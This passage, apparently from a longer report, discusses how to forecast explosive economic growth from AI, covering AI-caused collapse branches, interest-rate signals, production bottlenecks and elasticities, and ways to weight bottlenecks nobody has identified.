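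People could also lose control slowly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that steady improvements in AI could erode human influence over the economy, government and culture without any hostile system or sudden breakthrough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one version of this, in which AI displaces people from their jobs until they can't afford what they need to survive. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome because people could survive it and even prosper materially. They add that handing decisions to AI isn't enough to establish it, since people may still be able to take those decisions back.

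Suppose GWP grows by 30% a year while the share that goes to people shrinks by 30% a year. Human consumption then falls by 9% a year. After ten years, GWP is nearly 14 times as large and people consume 61% less. Most people living in this world would call it a collapse, even though it is close to qualifying for explosive growth by the usual measure.

Growth may not continue through such a change. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progresses without interruption while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment might instead lead to unrest, a ban on AI or a fall in demand that makes new data centres unprofitable. Growth would then slow before people had permanently lost control, resulting in stagnation or an ordinary collapse.

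The forecaster also has to decide what counts as output. GWP adds up goods at the prices buyers pay for them, and it is unclear what those prices would mean if all the buyers were machines. Output per person, which Davidson's tree uses, has no meaning after extinction, as on the extinction path in the Dallas Fed's chart. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that new AI products could make even ordinary GDP ambiguous, while physical growth is easier to measure. A sensible solution is to count only output that people consume or own as GWP, and to report machine production separately, for example by its energy use. High GWP would then mean that some people were alive to consume or own the output, but it wouldn't show how many benefited.

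### Why one might leave AI in the total

A separate branch requires more guesses than uniform scaling, which uses a single probability of collapse. The forecaster has to estimate the risk with virtual workers, the risk without them, whether the boom or the disaster comes first, and the effect on output. There is little evidence for any of these. Growiec and Prettner quote expert estimates of the risk of doom that range from about zero to almost 100%. Replacing one rough estimate with four even less certain ones can make a forecast look more precise than it is.

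Causes can also be impossible to separate. A terrorist might use AI to design a virus, or two countries might go to war over AI chip factories. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that misuse may begin with a system working as its makers intended. In gradual loss of control, no single system or event is responsible. Growiec and Prettner leave accidents and deliberate misuse out of their tree, so their p(doom) understates the total risk from AI. Someone who used it for the AI branch would have to look for the missing risk in estimates for war and pandemics, and might double-count or miss some of it.

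The forecaster can avoid most of this difficulty by estimating the probability of collapse from any cause twice, once assuming virtual workers arrive and once assuming they don't. The risk of an AI-designed virus then raises the first estimate, and the forecaster doesn't have to classify it as an AI disaster or a biological one. The first estimate can also account for ways AI might reduce other risks, for example by speeding up vaccine development.

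A separate branch for AI-caused collapse adds nothing for readers who only want the total chance of collapse. A planner who stores seeds or designs emergency shelters, for example, may need the chance of collapse by 2100 but not the growth outcomes. But even the total depends on the chance that virtual workers arrive. If that chance doubles, the AI part of the total should roughly double too, which is easy to forget if the forecast contains only one number.

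### Why interest rates can't supply the missing numbers

It would help to have a measure of AI risk that didn't depend on anyone's guess. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, can show when investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in thirty years have less reason to save now. So do people who expect to be dead. Either belief reduces saving and pushes rates up. In the simplest version of the theory,

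r ≈ ρ + δ + γg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the annual chance of extinction and g is the expected growth rate of consumption. If γ is 2, one extra point of expected growth raises the interest rate by two points. Two extra points of annual extinction risk have exactly the same effect.

Chow and colleagues support the growth half of the argument with inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and with inflation forecasts for 89 countries. In their data, higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates. If they are right, a jump in rates could be a sign that investors expect virtual workers soon, but it couldn't show what investors think will happen after that. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reaches the same conclusion with a more general model, in which extinction ("doom") and unlimited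 abundance ("bliss") affect asset prices identically.

The risk of an economic collapse that people survive may lower interest rates, while the risk of extinction would raise them. In the 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi mention that if bonds still pay out after a disaster, fear of the disaster makes them more valuable and lowers their yields. The two effects on rates could then cancel out.

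The evidence so far is also hard to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi studied US bond yields around 30 major AI releases from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. Taken at face value, their simplest model implies that an average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the annual chance of doom or bliss by about 0.1 percentage points.

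Good news about AI progress seems unlikely to make investors expect less from AI, so other explanations deserve some weight. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi explain that in models like this one, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, while those who set the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. If Maresca is right, low rates aren't good evidence that investors expect slow growth. A forecaster can watch interest rates for hints about timing but will need other evidence to find the risks for each branch.

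### The two methods compared

The following example uses Davidson's 2021 tree with two made-up risks. Collapse from causes other than AI has a 7% chance in every world. AI has a 20% chance of causing a collapse if virtual workers arrive and no chance if they don't. For now, the example assumes that any collapse comes early enough to rule out the growth outcome.

With virtual workers, the chance of avoiding collapse is 0.93 × 0.80 = 74.4%. Without them it is 93%. In Davidson's tree, 27.0% of the total probability is explosive growth with virtual workers and 1.1% is explosive growth without them. With a separate AI branch, the probability of explosive growth becomes

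27.0% × 0.744 + 1.1% × 0.93 ≈ 21%.

Uniform scaling uses the overall chance of avoiding collapse, which is 0.45 × 0.744 + 0.55 × 0.93 = 84.6% with Davidson's 2021 figure of 45% for the arrival of virtual workers. Multiplying the whole 28.1% for explosive growth by 0.846 gives 24%.

The 45% figure is out of date. Growiec and Prettner list recent estimates of when transformative AI will arrive, which range from 2027 to 2047, and their definition is at least as demanding as Davidson's. The table therefore also shows results for a 90% chance of arrival, with the rest of the tree unchanged.

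| Outcome | 45% arrival, separate branch | 45% arrival, uniform scaling | 90% arrival, separate branch | 90% arrival, uniform scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth | 21.1% | 23.8% | 40.4% | 41.3% |
| Significant increase | 5.4% | 6.1% | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Exponential growth | 21.2% | 20.2% | 10.6% | 10.2% |
| Sub-exponential growth | 36.9% | 34.6% | 14.6% | 13.8% |
| Collapse | 15.4% | 15.4% | 23.7% | 23.7% |

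If virtual workers have a 45% chance of arriving, using a separate branch instead of uniform scaling moves nearly three percentage points of probability from explosive growth to other outcomes, mostly slower ones. If the chance is 90%, it moves only one point. Nearly every world then has virtual workers, so a risk limited to those worlds affects almost every world, much as uniform scaling assumes. If v is the chance of arrival and a is the risk from AI given arrival, the branch multiplies the probability of explosive growth with virtual workers by 1 − a, while scaling multiplies it by 1 − va. The two are equal when v is 1.

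Even the larger gap is small compared with Davidson's own uncertainty about explosive growth. Misreading his tree would have caused a bigger error. The reader's second suggestion implied that the tree already included AI-caused collapse. If it had, only the 7% from other causes would be missing, and the probability of explosive growth would be 26% instead of 21%.

When virtual workers are very likely to arrive, the case for a branch depends on details that uniform scaling hides, chiefly timing. Suppose virtual workers have a 90% chance of arriving, the 20% risk from AI is spread evenly over the 40 years after they arrive, as in Jones's first model, and any boom begins as soon as they arrive. Most booms would then last ten years before a disaster, and the chance of explosive growth at some point would rise from 40% to 48%. If every AI disaster came after ten years of boom, that chance would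 be 50%. The total chance of collapse is 24% in all these cases.

Double counting has a smaller effect. Suppose that 5 of the 25 percentage points Davidson allowed for unanticipated bottlenecks were for AI reshaping society, and that the 20% risk from AI already includes the same events. Removing the overlap raises the chance of explosive growth from 40% to 42%.

The definition of output matters about as much as timing. If half of the AI disasters left machines expanding production at 30% a year without people, an observer who counted machine output would put the probability of explosive growth at 49%, but people would share in that growth in only 40% of worlds.

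### A rule for deciding

The forecaster can start by estimating the chance of collapse separately for worlds with and without virtual workers.

1. If the two chances are about the same, or the reader wants only the total, leave AI in the total. Recalculate the total whenever the chance of arrival changes.
2. If they differ, calculate the growth outcomes with both methods. If the results differ by less than the forecast's margin of error, uniform scaling is good enough for those outcomes, unless the next step applies.
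3. Use a separate branch, however small the difference, if an AI disaster could follow a boom, if machines could keep producing without people, or if someone will use the forecast to make decisions about AI.

Before using a branch, the forecaster should also decide where to count AI-driven stagnation, and count it only there. Under this rule, uniform scaling would have been adequate for someone in 2021 who wanted only a rough estimate of the chance of explosive growth without a collapse. A forecast made now that includes explosive growth from AI should have a separate branch for AI-caused collapse, since nobody can yet rule out a boom that comes before the disaster or continues after it.

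## Modelling the bottlenecks that can be named

A forecaster can't judge how much unknown limits might slow growth until the known ones are in the model. Suppose a forecaster assumes unlimited electricity, then allows a 25% chance of an unanticipated bottleneck. Part of that 25% covers a foreseeable shortage of electricity, and nobody can tell how much is left for surprises. Modellers usually represent known limits as a cap on output, a delay, or a fixed factor, meaning an input such as land whose supply can't grow much.

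### How one scarce input limits output

The growth equation Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α) can't represent a strict bottleneck, because output grows without limit if capital does, even when the number of workers stays the same. Economists who study bottlenecks use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution. For two inputs, X and Z, it is

Y = (a·X^ρ + (1 − a)·Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

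Here a is the weight on X, between 0 and 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. As σ approaches 1, the function becomes the Cobb-Douglas function. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so X^ρ shrinks towards zero as X grows, and eventually only the Z term matters.

If σ and a are both 0.5, one unit of each input gives one unit of output. With Z still at one unit, ten units of X raise output to 1.8, and a million raise it to just under 2. Output can exceed 2 only if Z increases.

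At an elasticity of zero, production needs its inputs in fixed proportions. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work, and AI makes 90 of those hours instant but leaves the other 10 unchanged. If everyone moves to the remaining work, the same workforce can make at most ten times as many products, however good the AI becomes. An economy growing at 30% a year reaches that limit in under nine years. If AI makes 95 of the hours instant, the limit is twentyfold, and the economy reaches it in about eleven years.

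Davidson's definition of explosive growth requires more than ten years of annual growth above 30%, so output has to rise nearly fourteenfold. Automating 90% of the work would not be enough in this example, but automating 95% would. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, uses an easier definition, which requires only that GWP in some year is more than 30% above its previous peak. A tenfold rise would therefore count if it came quickly.

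For other elasticities σ, let f be the share of work that AI can't do, and suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at the rest. If all workers and machines move to the tasks AI can't do, output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)). If none move, it rises by a factor of only (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Share of work not automated | Fixed proportions, workers move | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers move |
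|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 25% | 4 | 1.8 | 7.2 | 16 |
| 10% | 10 | 2.7 | 27 | 100 |
| 5% | 20 | 3.6 | 72 | 400 |

The table shows why forecasters who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree about growth. With a tenth of the work left to people, output might rise a hundredfold or less than threefold. Even the lower figures assume unlimited AI labour. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI adds only nine times the existing input to each task, output can rise no more than tenfold even with full automation. In 2023 they estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most.

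### The dispute over the elasticity

In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, his review of Davidson's 2021 report, Benjamin Jones called growth of 30% very unlikely, mainly because of bottlenecks. When people get very good at producing something, its price falls and it becomes a smaller part of the economy. In 2018 one Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine, but farming has shrunk from about half of GDP to a couple of per cent. Spending shifts to things that improve slowly. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster.

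In an exchange with Davidson, Jones calculated that making half of all tasks infinitely productive would raise income per person by only 50%. Davidson replied that output would rise fourfold. Both answers follow from the same formula if no workers or machines move to the remaining tasks. They differ because Davidson used an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 2/3, while Jones's figure corresponds to about 0.37. If workers and machines could move, output would rise threefold with Jones's elasticity and eightfold with Davidson's.

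Davidson also argued that AI could bring large gains without new technology or infrastructure. If everyone consumed as much as people who now spend $1 million a year, GWP per person would rise a hundredfold, which takes 18 years at 30% growth. Jones answered that poor countries already fail to use existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and that Davidson had not explained how AI would solve those problems. But he accepted that 30% growth was more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade, than for longer, and Davidson's definition of explosive growth requires little more than such a period.

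Measured elasticities don't settle the matter. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour in the United States. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite a survey of studies whose preferred estimate is 0.3. They add that even this may be too high for the elasticity between individual tasks, because firms automate more as labour becomes expensive, which makes capital and labour look more substitutable than the tasks are. Computers provide some evidence that the elasticity is below 1. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but computing's share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. With an elasticity above 1, cheaper computing should have raised that share. Still, all these estimates come from an economy in which people do much of the work, and the elasticity might be different when they do almost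 none of it.

### Weak links and the speed of automation

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between the two groups' growth forecasts to how seriously each takes such limits.

Jones and Tonetti first calculate what would happen if AI suddenly became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so infinite software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3. Cognitive work makes up about a third of GDP in their example, and automating all of it would raise GDP by about 19% if σ is 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports the same 19% from a later article by Jones, but for replacing half of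 all inputs. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2.

The 19% figure is for the case where displaced office workers add nothing elsewhere. If they could all do the remaining work as well as the people already doing it, GDP would rise by 78%. The actual increase would presumably be in between, since some accountants could retrain as electricians but few would be as good as existing electricians at first.

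In Jones and Tonetti's full model, new ideas improve machines and better machines take over more tasks, which speeds up both production and research. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti regard these cases as extremes and think reality is likely to be a mixture of them.

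In the slow case, it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether AI eventually automates every task or permanently leaves 3% to humans. A forecast to 2100 therefore depends far more on the speed of automation than on its final extent. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year since 1950. Erdil and Besiroglu instead consider automating a constant number of tasks each year, such as 1% of the original total.

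These two patterns lead to very different growth. If σ is 0.5 and displaced workers move to the remaining human tasks, output quadruples whenever the share of human tasks halves. When AI takes over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, every halving takes 34 years and growth stays at about 4%. When it takes over one percentage point of all tasks each year, the first halving takes 50 years, so growth is 2.8%. But the halving from 10% to 5% takes only five years, and growth reaches 32%. In the second pattern, slow growth during most of the transition does not imply that growth will stay slow.

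The historical estimate is shaky. Jones and Tonetti obtained it by asking ChatGPT to list tasks and judge which ones machines did in each decade, and they mark their numbers as preliminary. In their main estimate, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, but that minimum falls to 0.1 points if the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that the past is a poor guide because earlier machines each did a narrow range of tasks. The post reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in a later version of the fast case, but its author expects at least 30% by then, because robots would match typical human workers around 2030. It argues that the elasticity stops mattering once no essential task needs a person. That is true of the elasticity between human and machine work, but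 if energy becomes the scarce input, the elasticity between energy and other inputs limits growth in the same way.

### The main candidates

The table shows how the main known limits can enter a model.

| Limit | Form in the model | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that stay human | Cap, set by f and σ | Dexterous robots, and AI reliable enough to work unsupervised |
| Physical experiments | Delay in the growth of technology, A | Accurate simulations or faster instruments |
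| Energy and materials | Input with a maximum growth rate, and eventually a cap | More power stations and mines, or less use per unit of output |
| Land | Fixed factor | Denser building, or production that needs less space |
| Regulation | Cap if the law reserves tasks for people, delay if it requires approval | New laws, or pressure from countries with looser ones |
| Slow adoption | Delay between invention and use | Competition, or AI that handles the installation |
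| Preference for human services | Cap, through what people buy | A change in tastes |

People may keep doing some tasks because machines can't do them or because nobody trusts machines to do them alone. Jones and Tonetti's examples include rewiring an old building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case where AI is so hard to control that people have to keep a quarter of all tasks. With σ at 1/3, output then rises eightfold, which is too little to meet Davidson's definition.

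Experiments could limit growth even if AI did all the thinking. Benjamin Jones argues that many theories fit any set of facts, so scientists need new facts to choose between them. If that takes a bigger particle collider, they will have to wait for someone to build it. Suppose each round of research depends on a five-year trial. If every round doubles productivity, research adds about 15% a year to output. For 30% annual growth, each round would have to raise productivity 3.7-fold. Running many trials in parallel might make each round more productive, but each round would still take five years.

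Limits on energy and land would eventually end a boom, but they wouldn't prevent one that meets Davidson's definition. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the solar energy reaching the Earth is about a thousand times the energy people use. If output needed the same energy per unit as now, growth of 30% a year could continue for 26 years before reaching that limit. They also estimate that towns and other built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. At the same density, growth of 30% a year would fill the rest in 16 years.

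The speed of construction could matter much sooner. If electricity supply can grow by at most 15% a year, and each unit of output needs 2% less electricity every year, output can't grow faster than about 17% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China's economy sustained growth of around 10% and briefly reached about 15%. They think AI could help double that peak rate. That is possible, but China was copying factories and power stations that already existed elsewhere.

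Land and other fixed factors weaken the feedback from output to further growth. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model of research, growth keeps accelerating as long as doubling all the machines and AI workers, with no new technology, would raise output by at least 60%. Today's economies seem to be well above that threshold. But if land is hard to replace, it will become a tighter limit as everything else grows, so today's figure may be too high for a much larger economy.

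Regulation could cap growth or only delay it. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts health care at about 10% of GDP in rich countries. If laws required humans to do all of that work and AI made everything else instant, the tenfold limit would apply. Benjamin Jones expects resistance from doctors, pilots and public-sector unions. Davidson replies that a region that allowed automation would grow so fast that others would copy it or fall behind.

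Erdil and Besiroglu argue that restrictions fail, citing England's attempt to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got them out anyway, and Parliament repealed the bans by the 1840s. But England was trying to keep its technology from foreign rivals, not to restrain its own factories, so the example is weak evidence about whether a government can slow automation at home.

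Slow adoption spreads a gain over more years. A tenfold rise in output means average growth of 26% a year if it takes ten years, but 8% a year if it takes thirty. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as the main source of power in the American economy until 1920. Electric lighting and personal computers each took about 30 years to reach half of households.

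Some customers will want a human even if a machine does the job better, just as people still watch human chess players. Erdil and Besiroglu think this applies to perhaps 5% to 10% of the economy. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, output could still rise a thousandfold or more. With an elasticity of 0.3 and a 10% share, it could rise at most 27-fold, so their confidence depends heavily on people readily accepting more of other goods in place of human services. They add that energy use or chip production could still explode even if this preference held back GWP.

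### Erdil and Besiroglu's probabilities

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how likely each of nine objections is to block explosive growth. They give five a probability between 10% and 33%: regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, AI that is hard to control, and official statistics that miss the growth. They give the other four between 1% and 10%: research that proves harder than expected, the preference for human services, the failure of earlier inventions to speed up growth, and fundamental physical limits.

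If the nine objections were independent, the chance that none of them blocks explosive growth would be between 9% and 57% across those ranges. Erdil and Besiroglu's overall estimate is higher, between 33% and 66% by 2100, provided AI can do nearly all human work. They consider anything below 20% unreasonably low. They argue that the objections tend to be right or wrong together, because several depend on the same elasticity and very capable AI might find ways around many limits at once.

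This is a good argument against multiplying nine separate probabilities. A forecaster can account for the connection by using the same elasticity, within each run of the model, for every limit that depends on it. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate is still a judgement about how the arguments balance, and they made it before most of the recent progress in AI.

### Which limits bind now

The evidence from 2026 points mainly to slow adoption, regulation and tasks that machines still do badly. AI Frontiers reported in May, citing the US Census Bureau, that fewer than 10% of firms in most sectors had adopted AI. AI could pass medical licensing exams, but hospitals that wanted to use it had to deal with device approval, insurance rules and uncertainty about who is liable for its mistakes. Robots still struggled to fold laundry.

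AI Frontiers also found that patents per researcher had not risen and drug approvals had not become faster. This is weak evidence that experiments are holding back research, because patents and clinical trials take years and would barely reflect the latest AI systems. For a forecast, the yearly change in adoption is more informative than its level.

A limit that binds at 2% growth may matter less at 30%. For example, firms might adopt AI quickly once their competitors have, but then be unable to get enough electricity. A model that includes only today's tightest limit would miss this change. *GATE* (2025) is an interactive model that links computing power, better algorithms and automation to output. Forecasters can use it to explore how such assumptions interact.

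### Putting caps and delays together

When inputs have to be used in fixed proportions, the most restrictive one limits output. If energy allows output to rise a thousandfold but human tasks allow only a tenfold rise, output can rise only tenfold. Delays add up when one step has to wait for another, as when a hospital can't install a system before a regulator approves it. If the steps can happen at the same time, the total delay is only as long as the longest step.

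The table combines a cap with a delay. It assumes that the elasticity is 0.3, that workers can move to the remaining tasks, and that the whole gain is spread evenly over the transition.

| Share of work not automated | Growth over 12 years | Over 20 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 59% a year | 32% | 15% |
| 10% | 32% | 18% | 9% |
| 25% | 18% | 10% | 5% |

Three of the nine combinations meet Davidson's definition of explosive growth. With a 40-year transition, none does, even if people keep only 2% of the work. Someone who considered all nine equally likely would put the chance of explosive growth at one in three. Allowing for faster research could raise that estimate, while allowing for limits missing from the model could only lower it.

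## Giving weight to bottlenecks nobody has identified

A model that includes every limit its author can think of will still leave some out. Davidson's 2021 tree allowed for this with a 25% chance that an unanticipated bottleneck prevents explosive growth in a world where AI would otherwise cause it. Nobody can look up such a number, but psychologists have studied how people misjudge causes missing from a list, and a forecaster can check whether the number fits the rest of the forecast.

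### Where the 25% came from

Davidson wrote that he had done very little research on this question. He listed possible bottlenecks, including regulation, materials, experiments, the time people need to adjust to new inventions, and a possible limit on how fast any complex system can grow. He gave reasons to think that none of them was likely to prevent explosive growth, and chose 25%.

He had several reasons for optimism. Removing a bottleneck would be extremely profitable, and only one country would need to do it. Some businesses already grow by 30% a year, and people whose wealth rises that fast get used to it and want more. AI workers could work much faster than humans. Bacteria can double every ten minutes in ideal conditions, so complex systems can physically grow very quickly.

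Some of these reasons are weak. A business can grow by 30% a year by hiring workers and buying supplies from the rest of the economy, which the whole world can't do. Bacteria grow that fast only while they have plenty of food. The argument about a single country is weak because the tree measures world output. Suppose a country with a fifth of world output grows by 40% a year while everyone else grows by 2%. The country needs about eight years to become big enough to pull world growth above 30%. It must then keep growing at 40% for another ten years, by which time its output has risen more than 400-fold. The argument is much stronger if other countries soon copy the first.

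The 25% also covers identified limits, such as regulation and experiments, so a forecaster who has already modelled those would count them twice by subtracting the full 25%.

Davidson multiplied his 80% chance that AI tends to produce explosive growth by a 75% chance of no bottleneck, which gives 60%. He thought this might be too low, because he would have said about 75% if he had estimated the chance of explosive growth given virtual workers in a single step. To reach 75% while keeping the 80%, he would have had to cut the chance of a bottleneck from 25% to about 6%. In the main part of the report he says only that this chance is below 50%, so his statements are consistent with anything from about 6% to nearly 50%.

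Double counting may explain part of the mismatch. Davidson's 80% already included a ten-point reduction to allow for growth theories being wrong. A theory could be wrong because it omits an input that becomes scarce, which would be an unanticipated bottleneck. Without that reduction, the product rises to 0.90 × 0.75 = 68%, about halfway to his direct estimate.

### How people judge causes missing from a list

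In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They showed people a fault tree (a diagram of the ways something can go wrong) for a car that fails to start. The full version had six named categories, such as battery and ignition problems, and a seventh for all other problems. Some people saw a version with only three of the named categories. The researchers warned everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility, and asked how many of every 100 failures belonged in each category.

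People who saw a short list should have added the missing causes' share to "all other problems", but they added only a small part of it. The correct shares in the table come from the answers of people who saw the full list.

| Group | Share given to "other" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|
| Students, first short list | 14% | 47% |
| Students, second short list | 23% | 61% |
| Mechanics, first short list | 22% | 44% |

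The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, yet they gave the missing causes only half the weight they should have. In a follow-up experiment, people who saw a short list also thought the car was more likely to start. That experiment is closer to growth forecasting, which requires judging whether anything will go wrong as well as what.

Multiplying the 25% by two or three on this evidence would be a mistake, because the researchers had removed large, familiar causes that any driver could have remembered. People who saw the full list gave only 6% to 8% to "other". A forecaster who has worked through a long list of bottlenecks is more like them, though nobody knows how complete the forecaster's list is.

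A bias can also push the number up. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* proposes that people start by giving every listed possibility the same probability and then adjust too little. Its five studies found that the bias is weaker in people who know the subject, but that even leading experts in decision analysis have it. If the question is whether there will be a bottleneck, yes or no, people start at 50%. If "something else" is one of seven listed bottlenecks, it starts with a seventh of their combined probability.

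This bias could also have contributed to Davidson's mismatch. A forecaster who starts at 50% on each of two yes-or-no questions gets a product of 25%, but one who answers a single question about explosive growth starts at 50%. Forecasters can test for this bias by asking the same question in several forms. If the answers range from 10% to 40%, the forecast should show results for that whole range.

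### When the argument itself is wrong

A missing bottleneck is one example of a flaw in an argument, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose a way to allow for such flaws. They point out that a calculation gives the probability of an event only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

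P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster is one in a thousand if it is flawed, the overall probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure.

Flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In samples from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying.

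Error rates like 0.1% have hardly any effect on a probability near 75%. But the chance that growth theories omit something important is surely much higher, since they describe an economy that has never existed. Suppose a theory implies a 90% chance of explosive growth, but there is a 30% chance that it has a serious omission, in which case the chance of explosive growth is 20%. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 69%. With a 50% chance of a serious omission, it is 55%. The inputs are still guesses, but to use the formula, a forecaster must estimate the chance of explosive growth if the theory is wrong, which need not be zero.

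Two historical cases in *Probing the Improbable* involve an omitted factor. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He could not have included the heat from radioactivity, which nobody had discovered. Checking the model against known physics could have revealed the designers' mistake but not Kelvin's.

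In both cases the true figure was higher than the calculated one, so an omission doesn't always make an estimate too high. Davidson notes that economists in 1600 probably wouldn't have imagined the industrial revolution. His 2% chance of explosive growth without virtual workers partly allows for such surprises. Still, surprises probably make 30% growth less likely on balance, because many inputs have to expand quickly together and a shortage of any one could slow the rest.

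Davidson raised his estimate because different growth theories agreed, but those theories all assume that investment can expand nearly everything production needs. If some input can't expand, they may all be wrong, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent theories would be.

### What earlier forecasts missed

The 1960 curve that projected infinite world population in 2026 failed because people chose to have smaller families. Davidson uses the same change to explain why models of accelerating growth predict faster growth than has occurred in the world since 1960 and in the leading economies since 1900. To predict this slowdown, an economist in the 1870s who correctly understood how population and ideas drive growth would still have had to foresee that richer families would want fewer children. A survey of land, coal and iron would not have revealed the limit,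 because no physical resource had run out.

Forecasters have also expected obstacles that turned out to be weak, as the low forecasts of AI progress in the 2022 tournament show. Collecting only the forecasts that failed because of an unexpected limit would exaggerate how often such failures happen. Working out the true frequency would require a list of all comparable forecasts, including those unaffected by surprises, and nobody seems to have compiled one.

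### Probabilities for things nobody has thought of

Economists who study unawareness, the inability even to conceive of a possibility, argue that it can be meaningful to give a probability to an event nobody can describe. In Karni and Vierø (2014), *Awareness of Unawareness*, people's choices can reveal how likely they think they are to discover something they can't yet imagine. Vierø (2021), *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, extends this approach to event trees that cover long periods. A 25% chance of an unknown bottleneck is therefore a coherent belief, although this work can't show whether 25% is the right number.

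Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, examines rules for estimating the chance that the next thing someone encounters will be of a new kind. After T observations that include N different kinds, one such rule gives

P(next one is new) = (α × N + θ) / (T + θ).

Here θ sets how strongly the person expects novelty at the start, and α (at least 0 and below 1) sets how much each past surprise raises the expectation of more. When α is 0 and θ is 1, the formula becomes a rule that Augustus De Morgan published in 1838.

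Suppose a forecaster studies ten past booms that ended early and finds six different causes. De Morgan's rule gives a 1/11 = 9% chance that the cause of the next one will be new. With α at 0.5, the chance is 4/11 = 36%. If the ten booms had only two causes, it would be 18%. The higher α fits an argument by Simon Grant and John Quiggin that people who have often discovered things they were unaware of should expect to discover more. Schipper finds this argument compelling.

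These figures assume that some limit stops growth. If the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that any limit, known or unknown, will stop growth, then 36% implies an 18% chance that an unknown one will. The rule also treats past and future cases as similar, so it may not suit the first economy with virtual workers. But the rule is a useful check on a number chosen by intuition.

The forecaster also has to decide how to update the forecast when somebody discovers a new bottleneck. Under a rule called "reverse" Bayesianism, the relative odds of the outcomes already considered stay the same when a new possibility appears. Uniform scaling for collapse follows this rule, but the rule is usually wrong for bottlenecks. If researchers find a limit that applies only above 10% growth, explosive growth becomes less likely but stagnation does not. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020)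 develops a model that lets these odds change, since learning of a new possibility can bring information about the old ones.

### Many small obstacles

Each unknown obstacle might seem too unlikely to matter. But if there are ten independent obstacles and each has a 5% chance of preventing explosive growth, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

The inputs are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. Twenty such obstacles would give 64%, while ten with a 2% chance each would give 18%.

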